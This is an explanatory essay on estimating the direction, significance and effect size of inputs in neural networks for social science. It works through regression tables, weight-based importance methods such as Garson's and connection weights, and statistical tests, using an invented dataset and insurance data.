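# Direction, significance and effect size for the inputs of deep neural networks in social science

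## What a regression table reports and why a trained network does not report it

Regression is the standard tool of quantitative social science. A researcher records an outcome, such as well-being or medical spending, and a set of explanatory variables, or inputs, for many people, then fits an equation relating the outcome to the inputs. Statistical software prints a table with one row per input. From each row a reader can get a direction (whether the outcome tends to rise or fall as the input rises, with the other inputs held fixed), a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the input had no influence) and an effect size (how much the input matters, in units of the outcome or, after one more calculation, as a share of the outcome's variance).

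A neural network also predicts an outcome from inputs. It is a chain of simple calculations containing adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. Networks can capture curves and combinations of inputs that nobody wrote into an equation, and on some data they predict much better than regression. But training produces a list of weights and a measure of accuracy, with no row for income or schooling like those in a regression table. Since the 1990s, researchers in several fields have looked for ways to produce such rows.

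### One row of the table

McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, fit an ordinary linear regression to the records of 1,338 people with health insurance in the United States. The outcome is the year's medical expenses on each person's plan, in thousands of dollars. In the row for age, the coefficient is 0.257, the standard error is 0.012 and the p-value is below 0.001.

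The coefficient is a slope. Take two people of the same sex, region, body mass index, smoking status and number of children, one of them a year older, and the equation predicts 257 dollars more for the older one. The plus sign gives the direction. (Whether growing older *causes* the spending depends on assumptions that no table contains.)

The standard error estimates how far that slope would wander if the researcher could collect 1,338 fresh records again and again and refit the equation each time:

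standard error = √( s² ÷ [(n − 1) × variance of the input × (1 − R²ⱼ)] )

Here s² is the variance that the equation leaves unexplained, n is the number of cases, and R²ⱼ is the share of this input's variance that the other inputs account for. The standard error shrinks with more cases and grows when the input nearly duplicates another, because R²ⱼ is then close to 1.

The slope for age is about 21 times its standard error. If age had no influence, chance would almost never produce a ratio that far from zero, so the p-value is tiny. The slope for sex is −0.131, with a standard error of 0.333 and a p-value of 0.693. If sex made no difference in the population, about 69 samples in 100 would give a slope at least that far from zero. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated slope, so for age it runs from 0.23 to 0.28. If a researcher computed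 such intervals for many samples, about 95 percent of them would contain the true slope, provided the equation has the right form.

The 257 dollars are already an effect size, but they do not compare easily with the slope for body mass index, since a year and an index point are different units. Researchers therefore also work with shares of variance. The basic quantity is R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for:

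R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average outcome)

The psychologist Jacob Cohen turned it into a ratio, f². For a whole model, f² = R² ÷ (1 − R²). For a single input V it is

f² of V = (R² − R² without V) ÷ (1 − R²)

where "R² without V" comes from a second model that leaves V out. The top of the fraction is the variance that V alone adds, and the bottom is what the full model still leaves unexplained. Messner (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing and Machine Learning*, gives the customary reading in the behavioral sciences: an f² below 0.02 is trivial, from 0.02 small, from 0.15 medium, and from 0.35 large.

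Common software often leaves this number out, but the researcher can calculate it by running two regressions. In linear regression one is enough, because the f² of an input equals the squared ratio of its coefficient to its standard error, divided by the number of cases minus the number of coefficients (here 1,338 − 9 = 1,329). For the insurance data, f² is about 0.35 for age, on the border between medium and large, and 2.5 for smoking. For the number of children it is 0.009, which is trivial, yet the p-value is below 0.001 because with 1,338 cases even a trivial effect is easy to tell from chance. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* gives this as one reason to report magnitude as well as significance. It adds that effect sizes let later researchers combine studies and work out how many cases a new study needs.

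### An invented data set with known answers

Nobody knows the true influence of age on medical bills, so real data cannot show whether a method gets the answer right. Invented data can. Suppose that for every person

well-being = 2 × income − hours² + noise

Income, hours and schooling each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Hours is the deviation from average working hours, so −1 means working rather less than average and +1 rather more. People at either value have lower well-being than someone who works average hours. The noise has variance 4. Schooling is not in the equation, so it has no influence of its own.

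The three inputs are independent in the first version of the data. In the second, income and schooling have a correlation of 0.9. Related measures of social position also tend to be correlated in surveys.

Income contributes 4 to the variance of the outcome, hours squared contributes 2 and noise contributes 4, for a total of 10, so no model can do better than R² = 0.60. A linear regression on a very large sample gives a coefficient of 2 for income and 0 for both schooling and hours, with an R² of 0.40. The coefficients for income and schooling are correct. The coefficient for hours is zero because the outcome rises with hours below the average and falls above it, and the two halves cancel.

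| | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | slope of 2 | rises, then falls | none |
| Linear coefficient (both versions) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Printed standard error, 1,000 cases, version one | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Printed standard error, 1,000 cases, version two | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| f² from the linear regression, version one | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| f² from the linear regression, version two | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
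| f² with the true function, version one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| f² with the true function, version two | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reader of the linear rows would dismiss hours, although it accounts for a fifth of the variance in well-being, a large effect by Cohen's thresholds. The printed standard error for hours is also too small, because the usual formula wrongly assumes that the errors have the same variance at every value of hours. The coefficient's standard deviation across samples is actually about 0.12, so roughly one sample in five would show hours as significant at the 5 percent level, with its sign determined by chance.

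In version two, the equation still contains 2 × income, but the f² of income under the true function drops from 1.00 to 0.19 because schooling can account for most of the variance that income explains. An input's share of unique variance therefore depends on which other inputs are in the model.

A neural network is not necessary for these data. A researcher who plotted well-being against hours would see the arch and add a squared term. A generalised additive model, which draws a separate smooth curve for each input and adds the curves up, would find the arch without the researcher specifying its shape. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on 430 data sets and found that neither was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on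 those with more inputs. Their real advantage is with combinations of inputs that the researcher did not think of. In the insurance data, a high body mass index raises the bills of smokers far more than those of non-smokers. McInerney and Burke's smallest network predicted these bills better than both the linear regression and the additive model. Its typical error on cases outside the training data was about 4,600 dollars, against 6,100 for the regression.

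### How a network gets from inputs to a prediction

A neural network passes its inputs through hidden units to produce a prediction. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. One popular function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. A deep network has several layers of hidden units, and each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Much applied work on tabular data uses shallow networks, though. McInerney and Burke note that 70 percent of the studies in Doohan and colleagues' review that reported network depth used a single hidden layer.

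Four hidden units are enough for a rough model of the invented data:

| Hidden unit | Weight on income | Weight on hours | Weight on schooling | Weight in the final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.2 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The constant in the final sum is 0.75. Take a person with income 1 and hours 1.5. Unit A passes on 1.5. Unit B has a sum of −1.5 and passes on 0. Unit C passes on 1 and unit D 0. The prediction is 0.75 − 2.2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = −0.55, while the true function gives −0.25. Units A and B together make a tent shape that approximates the arch, and C and D make a straight line in income. This network reaches an R² of about 0.575. More hidden units would round off the tent and bring R² closer to 0.60.

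Training sets the weights, starting from small random values. The computer predicts the outcomes for a small random batch of cases, measures the squared error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error. It then repeats this with the next batch, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. After many passes through the data, the researcher stops training, usually when the error on a held-out set of cases no longer improves.

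### Different weights, same predictions

A network's weights cannot be read as coefficients, because they can change without changing any prediction. In the table above, the first hidden unit has a weight of 1 on hours. If we swap units A and B, so that B's numbers are in the first row and A's are in the second, the weight on hours in the first row becomes −1. Every person's prediction stays the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

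A researcher can put four hidden units in 24 different orders without changing the network's predictions. With 64 units, the number of orders is about 10 to the power 89. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey this and other ways to change a network's weights while keeping its predictions the same. If the units use the S-shaped curve known as tanh, the researcher can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit. If they use the zero-or-positive curve of the example, she can multiply the weights into a unit by any positive number and divide the weight out of it by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scaling factor for each hidden unit, in addition to the reorderings. So the weight on hours in the first row could be 1, −1 or 500, and the network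 would fit the data equally well.

Spare units make the problem worse. One unit could do the job of units C and D. If C has a constant of 10, its sum is positive for any realistic income, and if 20 is then subtracted from the constant at the end, the final weight of D can be zero. D's weights on the inputs can then take any value, including a large weight on schooling, without changing the network's predictions.

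This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to test whether an input matters. McInerney and Burke tried the natural test of whether all the weights leading out of an input are zero. They generated data from networks of known shape and counted how often an input with no influence tested as significant. The rate should be 5 percent, and with two or four hidden units it was close. With six hidden units and only three inputs that mattered, the rate was 49 percent in samples of 500 cases and still 30 percent in samples of 2,000.

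They advise researchers to keep the hidden layer no larger than the input layer. But the networks that failed had six inputs and six hidden units, which is within that limit. Failure depended on how many inputs really matter, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. In the insurance data, they tried two to five hidden units, and age was significant with every number except four.

### One input, many slopes

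Even if someone solved the problem of the weights by looking only at predictions, one number may not sum up an input's slope. It can in a linear regression because the slope is the same for everybody. For the invented data, a network that has learned the true function has a slope of −2 × hours, which is +2 for a person one unit below average hours and −2 for a person one unit above. The average of the slopes is zero, although each slope is correct.

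Averages over the whole sample can also hide less drastic patterns. For each value of an input, McInerney and Burke plot how much the average prediction changes when the input goes up by a fixed amount. In their network, extra body mass raises predicted medical charges between an index of roughly 20 and 35, and hardly at all outside that range. Age raises predicted charges for both smokers and non-smokers, but much more for young smokers than for older ones. The linear regression gives one slope for body mass index, 0.339, which is a sort of average over people for whom the real slope is higher and people for whom it is close to zero.

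*A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in planning a study's sample size. Researchers usually calculate how many cases they need from the f² of a single linear model, which can be misleading when the relation is curved. In the invented data, the f² is 0.67 for the whole linear model and 1.5 for the true function. The paper proposes fitting separate straight lines in separate regions of the data and combining the results. Splitting hours at the average would reveal two opposite slopes, but the researcher would no longer have one coefficient to put in the table.

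With a network, the researcher therefore has to choose which single number to report for an input. It could be the average slope, the average size of the slope regardless of sign, the slope for a typical person, or the accuracy lost without the input. The estimand is the quantity in the population that a calculation is supposed to estimate. In a linear regression the model determines the estimand, and few users think about it. In a network the choice matters, because for the hours input the results range from no effect to a large effect.

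### Random starts and early stops

The formula for the standard error above works because a linear regression has exactly one best solution. Fitting it twice to the same data gives the same coefficients, so all the uncertainty comes from the sample, and the formula describes that uncertainty.

A neural network can reach different solutions when it is trained repeatedly on the same data. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes training a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 different solutions, each of which gave a different picture of the data but had about the same error on test data (cases kept out of training and used only to check the model).

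Some of that variety is harmless, because reordering hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but networks can also learn different functions that predict almost equally well. In version two of the invented data, one network might learn 2 × income and ignore schooling, while another might learn 1 × income + 1 × schooling, which gives schooling as steep a slope as income. The first network reaches an R² of 0.60 and the second 0.58, and a researcher with 100 test cases could not reliably tell which is better.

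The theory that gives other models their standard errors extends to networks in principle. It assumes that the fit to the data, plotted against the weights, has a single smooth peak and that the estimate is at the top of it. The sharper the peak, the smaller the standard errors. A network's fit has many equal peaks, and spare hidden units create flat ridges where the sharpness is zero. If training is stopped early, the estimate is on a slope rather than at a peak. McInerney and Burke get usable standard errors, but only by keeping the hidden layer small, adding a small penalty on large weights and starting the training from ten random points.

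In *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), the statistical programmer Bob Carpenter argues that a researcher can replace the linear part of a regression with a network and otherwise proceed as before, including when calculating uncertainty. His case is good for the uncertainty of *predictions*, but he agrees that the network's weights "don't have natural interpretations", whereas the coefficient of a linear model is the slope. In the discussion under his post, he repeats a colleague's joke that "the most important parameter in an ML model is the random seed", the number that fixes the starting weights.

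Resampling is the other standard way to estimate uncertainty without formulas. The researcher draws new samples from her own data, refits the model on each and measures how much the results vary. As one reader of Carpenter's post objected, this is impractical for a large network that takes hours or days to fit, but a small network can be trained on a survey of 1,000 people in seconds. A harder problem is choosing which result to compare, because a given weight plays a different role in each refit. The slope at a given point and the loss of accuracy without an input are the same quantities each time, although their spread combines variation from the sample with variation from the starting weights.

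### A good fit that means little

A linear regression with three inputs can overstate its fit only slightly. On 1,000 cases of the invented data, the R² computed on the cases used to estimate the coefficients would exceed the true value of 0.40 by about 0.002 on average.

Doohan and colleagues cite a proof that certain networks with two hidden layers can fit any data set exactly once the number of hidden units is about the square root of the number of cases. For 1,000 people that means some tens of units, which is small by current standards. Such a network also fits the noise, so its R² on the training data would be 1.00 even though no model can achieve an R² above 0.60 on new people.

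Overfitting also distorts the effect size. Suppose schooling does not help predict new cases, but an overfitted network has a training R² of 0.99 with schooling among the inputs and 0.97 without it. Cohen's formula gives (0.99 − 0.97) ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, almost six times the threshold for a large effect. In linear regression, the F-test compares the fit of two models and corrects for the number of coefficients in each. The same correction is unreliable for a network because the number of weights is a poor guide to how much freedom training used, particularly if training was stopped early. Computing everything on test data avoids this problem, but it leaves fewer cases for training, which is a serious drawback in small surveys, and the result has its own sampling error.

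### Explaining and predicting

None of this bothers someone who only wants good predictions. Breiman divided statistics into two cultures. People in the first, where he put 98 percent of statisticians, assume that some equation generated the data, estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. People in the second, where neural networks developed, treat the process that generated the data as a black box, look for an algorithm that predicts well, and judge it on test data.

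Breiman objected to data modeling because its conclusions are about the equation, and they may be wrong if the equation is a poor copy of nature. One of his examples is a study of sex discrimination that regressed faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5 percent level, and readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Hardly anyone asked whether a linear equation could have produced the data. Checking the fit would not necessarily have helped. In a simulation he ran with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

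In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes explanation from prediction and describes how social scientists use regression to test causal theories. They start with a theory that one thing causes another, choose measurable stand-ins for both, and check whether the estimated link has the predicted sign and is statistically significant. The function must be one they can map onto the theory, and she writes that researchers therefore consider neural networks "ill-suited for explanatory modeling". Of 1,072 papers published in two leading information systems journals between 1990 and 2006, 52 made empirical claims about prediction, and seven of those tested them properly.

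She also explains why a model that predicts well may not explain well. The expected error on a new case has three parts: the noise, the square of the bias (how far the model is off on average) and the variance (how much the fitted model changes from sample to sample). Someone who wants to explain tries mainly to remove bias, while someone who wants to predict will accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance, so a model that is wrong about the mechanism can predict better than the right one. The difference is clearest when inputs are correlated. In version two of the invented data, the standard error of income more than doubles, which seriously weakens a hypothesis test, but the R² stays at 0.40, so the forecast is no worse.

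The invented data support both Breiman's and Shmueli's arguments. The linear regression has the right slope for income but is wrong about hours, as Breiman would expect. The network that learned half income and half schooling predicts far better (0.58 against 0.40) and gets hours right, but it is wrong about schooling, as Shmueli would expect. The regression's mistake about hours showed up in its accuracy on new cases, whereas the network's mistake about schooling would barely affect its accuracy.

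Since then the social sciences have moved some way toward prediction, though it is hard to say how far. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), by the mid-2010s the success of prediction from large data sets and the failure of many published findings to replicate had led to calls for reform, and a few people predicted the end of theory. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, traced 255 techniques through 4.9 million publications and found that deep learning has grown faster than the general literature in every domain since about 2015. In the social sciences, regression's share within individual fields was stable or slightly higher after 2015 than before, but its yearly share across the whole domain fell. They counted papers that name a technique in the title or abstract, and sociologists who run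 an ordinary regression often do not mention it there, so the number who still depend on regression is surely higher than these counts suggest.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that researchers in public administration and neighboring fields judge a relationship by the significance of its coefficient and rarely check how well the model predicts new cases. They also list 13 social science studies that tried to explain a machine learning model. Only two of these chose a neural network, and ten used Shapley values, which split each prediction into contributions from the inputs. Such explanation methods rank inputs and draw curves, but in their usual form they come without p-values, so a reader cannot tell whether the lowest-ranked input has a small influence or none.

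A 2026 editorial in the *Journal of Marketing* urges authors to report exact p-values and effect sizes that show whether a result matters in practice. Messner (2026), in *Effect Sizes in Marketing Research*, welcomes the editorial but objects that it leaves out the f² of individual inputs, which fits the usual question of whether one variable adds anything to the others. He thinks researchers can extend f² to neural networks, but only "more tentatively".

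## Reading influence from the connection weights

The oldest attempts to measure the influence of a network's inputs use its connection weights. In 1991 G. D. Garson published an algorithm that turns these weights into one percentage for each input. Ecologists, hydrologists and chemists adopted it, and some social scientists use it today.

### Garson's shares

Training rarely leaves weights of exactly zero, so the next example uses a less tidy version of the four-unit network for the invented data. As before, its hidden units pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero, and they have no constants.

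| Hidden unit | Weight on income | Weight on hours | Weight on schooling | Weight in the final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| D | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −2 |

Units C and D add up to 1.8 × income + 0.2 × schooling, and units A and B form the tent in hours, which the stray weights tilt slightly. In version one of the data, the network's R² is about 0.56. Its average slopes over everybody are 1.8 for income, 0.2 for schooling and 0 for hours.

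Kingston, Maier and Lambert describe Garson's method in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. The first step multiplies each weight into a hidden unit by that unit's weight in the final sum and drops the sign. For unit A this gives 0.25 for income, 2.0 for hours and 0.25 for schooling. The second step divides each product by the unit's total, here 2.5, which gives 10, 80 and 10 percent. Unit B has the same percentages, and C and D each have 90, 0 and 10. The third step adds up each input's percentages over the four units, which gives 200 for income, 160 for hours and 40 for schooling. Rescaling these sums to total 100 gives Garson's shares, which are 50 percent for income, 40 for hours and 10 for schooling.

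That describes this network fairly well, and it gives hours the weight that the linear regression missed. But the final weights cancel out of the calculation, because every product in unit A contains the same 2.5 and so does the unit's total, by which each product is divided. A unit whose output barely affects the prediction therefore counts as much as any other. To correct this, some later users multiply each unit's percentages by the size of its final weight before adding them up, as in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*. In the example this changes the shares only slightly, to 46, 44 and 10.

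Neither version shows the direction of an input's influence, because both discard the signs of the weights. As Kingston and colleagues point out, both versions also add the effects of an input that raises the prediction through one unit and lowers it through another, when those effects should cancel.

Garson shares can also be misread as shares of explained variance. Hu, Song and Peng (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*, trained a network on 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan, China, to predict happiness from 54 ratings of people's surroundings, and then computed Garson shares. The ratings for health and comfort got 25.6 percent and those for safety 17.7 percent, and they write that these two categories "alone explain 43.267% of the model's variance". Garson shares don't measure explained variance, since they add up to 100 percent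 whether the network's R² is 0.9 or 0.1. The 17.7 percent also doesn't show that safety is especially important. A category's share is the sum of the shares of its ratings, and safety has nine of the 54, so it would get 16.7 percent if every rating counted the same.

### Keeping the sign

The connection-weight method uses the same products but keeps their signs and skips the division:

connection-weight sum of an input = sum over hidden units of (weight into the unit × the unit's weight in the final sum)

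The four products for income are −0.25, +0.25, +1.8 and +1.8, which sum to 3.6. The sum for schooling is 0.4. For hours it is −2.0 + 2.0 = 0, so the method makes the same mistake as the linear regression.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested this method against others then common in ecology. An earlier comparison had used real data, so they simulated data with known relationships. The ranking by connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the most widely used in ecology, came last. Only the connection weights consistently put all the inputs in the right order. This is good evidence that the method works for inputs that push the outcome in one direction. An input like hours, whose slopes cancel out, would rank at the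 bottom next to schooling.

### A test by shuffling

Neither number comes with a p-value, but in 2002 Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed a way to get one. The researcher trains the network and records the products, the sums and Garson's shares. She then shuffles the outcome among the cases, so that each person's inputs go with somebody else's well-being, trains a new network on the shuffled data and records the same numbers. After many repetitions, she has the range of values that chance alone produces. If an input's real value is more extreme than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, she calls the input significant at the 5 percent level.

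Kingston and colleagues tried a variant of this on an artificial time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier. They started with 15 earlier values as inputs and five hidden units, deleted whatever tested as insignificant, retrained the network, and repeated. This left the three correct inputs and no hidden units, which the network didn't need because the series is linear. The remaining weights were close to the true ones (0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, against 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5). The procedure took four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with another.

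The test has weaknesses that this example does not show. Shuffling the outcome breaks its link to all the inputs at once, so the test compares the network with networks trained on data in which nothing predicts well-being, but the researcher wants to know whether schooling matters when income does. In version two of the invented data, a network that has split the slope between income and schooling will give schooling a sum far outside the shuffled range, so schooling will come out as significant. There is also a problem with Garson's shares. With three inputs, the shuffled networks give each input a share of about a third on average, so an input with a real but modest influence and a share of 20 percent does not stand out.

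### Same predictions, different shares

We can add two hidden units, E and F, to the network, each with a weight of 1 on schooling and 0 on every other input. E has a final weight of 3 and F has −3, so their contributions cancel and no prediction changes. Garson's algorithm still counts both units, and schooling's share rises from 10 to 40 percent, ahead of income's.

This change does not affect the connection-weight sum, because 3 − 3 = 0, but other changes that preserve the predictions can. If we give unit C a large constant so that it can also replace D, as in the earlier example of a spare unit, and then delete D, the predictions stay the same but the sum for income falls from 3.6 to 1.8.

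| | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope of the network, all three versions | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Garson's share, four units | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Garson's share, with E and F added | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Garson's share, with C and D merged | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| Connection-weight sum, four units | 3.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Connection-weight sum, with E and F added | 3.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
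| Connection-weight sum, with C and D merged | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The reason is in the formula for the network's slope. For a given person, the slope of the prediction in one input is

sum over hidden units of (weight into the unit × slope of the unit's curve at that person's values × the unit's final weight)

The connection-weight method leaves out the middle factor, the slope of each unit's curve, which is equivalent to setting that slope to 1 for every unit. For the zero-or-positive curve, the factor is 1 when the unit's sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. For a person with income 1, hours 1.5 and average schooling, units A and C are on and B and D are off, so the slope for hours is 0.8 × −2.5 = −2.0 and the slope for income is −0.25 + 1.8 = 1.55. The connection-weight sum treats all four units as on. After the merger, C is on for everybody, so the sum for income equals the average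 slope. With the S-shaped tanh curve, the factor is close to 1 only while a unit's sum is close to zero. With the logistic curve, which many early networks used, it is never above a quarter.

Networks with canceling or saturated units do occur in practice. After the first round of their procedure, Kingston and colleagues had a network with all 15 inputs and two hidden units. The connection-weight sums for two irrelevant inputs, the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, were both about 3.5, while the largest sum for a relevant input was −1.34. The network's error was 0.542, against 0.544 for the correct network, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the wrong one. The two sets of predictions looked almost identical on a plot.

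*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) notes that these weight-based measures were designed for networks with one hidden layer and are unlikely to work well in deeper ones, because a unit's outgoing weights mean nothing when the unit is inactive. The standard R function for Garson's algorithm accepts only one hidden layer and one outcome.

### Weights as parameters

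A more principled approach treats the weights like regression coefficients. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the procedures for training networks are "inherently statistical techniques", so the theory of estimation applies to them. In large samples, the estimated weights follow a normal distribution around the weights that best fit the population, and their standard errors depend on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their estimates. A researcher could then test a weight in the same way as a regression coefficient.

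Reordering the hidden units produces equal peaks, which cause no serious problem for this theory because the researcher can work at any one of them. The flat ridges produced by superfluous units do cause a serious problem. Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* gives the smallest example, in which the true function is a single tanh unit and the researcher fits a network with two. One set of perfect solutions gives the second unit a final weight of zero, so its input weight can be anything. Another gives both units the same input weight, and their final weights can be any pair that adds up to the true one. Along these ridges the standard error is infinite.

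The usual tests then fail, and more data does not help. In an ordinary model, adding superfluous parameters improves the fit by chance, and the improvement follows a known distribution (chi-square) whatever the sample size. Fukumizu proved that in a tanh network with one input and at least one superfluous unit, the probability that the improvement exceeds any fixed limit approaches 1 as the sample grows. With enough data, a test with the usual threshold would therefore reject the true, smaller network almost every time.

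White's theory also assumes that training reaches the peak. *Online Steepest Descent Yields Weights with Nonnormal Limiting Distribution* proves that a single weight updated after every observation with steps of constant size never settles, and that its long-run distribution is not normal in general. Earlier proofs of normality covered only the limit in which the step size goes to zero.

### A small network and a joint test

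If superfluous units cause the problem, the researcher can try to remove them before running any tests. Economists discussed this early on. In *Model selection in neural networks*, Anders and Korn compared five strategies for choosing a network by statistical procedures and recommended that such analysis become routine.

McInerney and Burke (2022), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, choose both the hidden units and the inputs by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Apart from a constant, and with normally distributed errors, it is

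BIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors ÷ n) + ln(n) × number of parameters

and lower is better. Their procedure fits networks with every number of hidden units up to a maximum, each from several random starts, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. It then drops inputs one at a time as long as the BIC falls, and finally tries small changes in both directions.

A hidden unit has five parameters (three input weights, a constant and a final weight). With 1,000 cases of the invented data, these add 5 × 6.9, or about 35 points, to the BIC penalty, so the unit is worth keeping only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than 3 percent. Unit D does not, because unit C can serve the same function. In a network with three units, dropping schooling lowers the penalty by 21 points and worsens the fit by only about 3, so schooling is dropped even in version two, where its correlation with income is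 0.9. Dropping income in version two would worsen the BIC by roughly 170 points.

After choosing a network, the researcher can test an input. In their work on insurance bills, McInerney and Burke use a Wald test of the hypothesis that all the weights leading out of an input are zero. For a single weight, the test statistic is the squared ratio of the weight to its standard error. For several, it combines the squared ratios and allows for correlations between the estimates, and the 5 percent threshold rises with the number of weights, from 3.84 for one to 5.99 for two. A joint test suits a network because reordering the units or flipping their signs does not change its result. Opposite weights also do not cancel, so in the invented data, weights on hours of 0.8 and −0.8 are both evidence against zero.

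The insurance network has two hidden units:

| Input | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Joint p-value | p-value in the linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.65 | 0.06 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Sex (male) | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.101 | 0.693 |
| Body mass index | 0.02 | 3.49 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Children | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Smoker | 1.78 | 14.54 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
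| South-east region | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| South-west region | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.045 |

Unit 2 responds mainly to smoking and body mass index, the pair whose combination the linear regression does not capture. The p-values mostly agree with the regression's. The weight from sex into unit 1 is significant at the 5 percent level on its own, but sex as a whole is not, which is why the joint test is preferable. The table has no column for the direction or size of an effect, which McInerney and Burke read from curves of the predictions.

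McInerney and Burke's simulations show that the test can work. With two hidden units and 500 cases, it detected a weak input in more than 99 percent of samples, compared with about 60 percent for a test of just one of that input's weights. They attribute the high rate of false positives with six hidden units and three relevant inputs to the network having more hidden units than relevant inputs. That explanation is incomplete, because a network with six units and five relevant inputs also has more units than relevant inputs, and its rate was between 3.5 and 6.4 percent, as it should be. In all these simulations, the fitted network had the same number of hidden units as the one that generated the data, which researchers cannot count on.

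The small penalty on large weights that they recommend usually lets the software compute a p-value, but it does not make the p-value correct. In the failing case, the matrix of variances needed for the test was unusable in more than half of the samples without the penalty, even with 5,000 observations, and usable in more than 96 percent with it. But the false positive rates of 30 to 49 percent come from the runs with the penalty.

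Using the same data to choose the network and to test it is another difficulty. The search keeps inputs because they improve the fit in this sample, so their p-values afterwards are too small. McInerney and Burke list this as a problem for future work.

The method is of little use for a large network. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,929 parameters. With 1,000 cases, its BIC penalty would be about 34,000 points, which no realistic improvement in fit could offset, so selecting by BIC would always produce a tiny network. If a researcher keeps the large network anyway because it predicts better, its thousands of weights have no unique values, and the Wald test has no sound basis.

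### Newer work on the weights

Counting every weight may overstate how flexible a network is. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) instead estimates an effective number of parameters from cross-validation, by repeatedly fitting the model with some cases left out and then predicting those cases. In an example with records of 189 births, the paper compares this estimate with an older measure of flexibility, because a gap between the two can be a sign that the model is wrong. Such counts seem unlikely to help in choosing a network for testing, since McInerney and Burke found that earlier alternatives to the raw count penalize networks with superfluous units too lightly.

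The idea behind Garson's shares is also used in sparse networks, where training has removed most of the weights. *Self-Consistent Equation-guided Neural Networks for Censored Time-to-Event Data* (2025), which concerns survival times, ranks inputs by the total weight the network assigns to them and keeps those that score above the average of a set of auxiliary variables. If an input's total is zero, no path connects it to the prediction, so it has no influence. But an input can also have large weights on several paths and no influence, as units E and F show. Such pairs are less likely in a sparse network but still possible.

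Other papers do not interpret the weights at all. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) develops large-sample theory for the fitted function instead, because the weights are not unique. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) takes the same approach and tests the function's derivatives, which are identical in every network that makes the same predictions.

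## Forecasting wars with a neural network: Beck, King and Zeng and their critics

A researcher can also ignore the weights and look only at what the trained network predicts. In *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, the best-known early example in political science, Beck, King and Zeng (2000) trained a network to forecast which pairs of countries would come into military conflict in a given year. They presented their results in graphs instead of a table of coefficients. In 2004 three other political scientists objected in the same journal, the *American Political Science Review*. They doubted that the network forecast better than a regression or was much use for testing hypotheses.

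### Small effects for most pairs, large ones for a few

Beck and colleagues thought statistical research on war had a poor record. Findings changed from article to article, often because researchers included slightly different countries or coded a variable slightly differently. As far as Beck and colleagues knew, no statistical model of annual data had ever given a probability above one half to a conflict that then happened.

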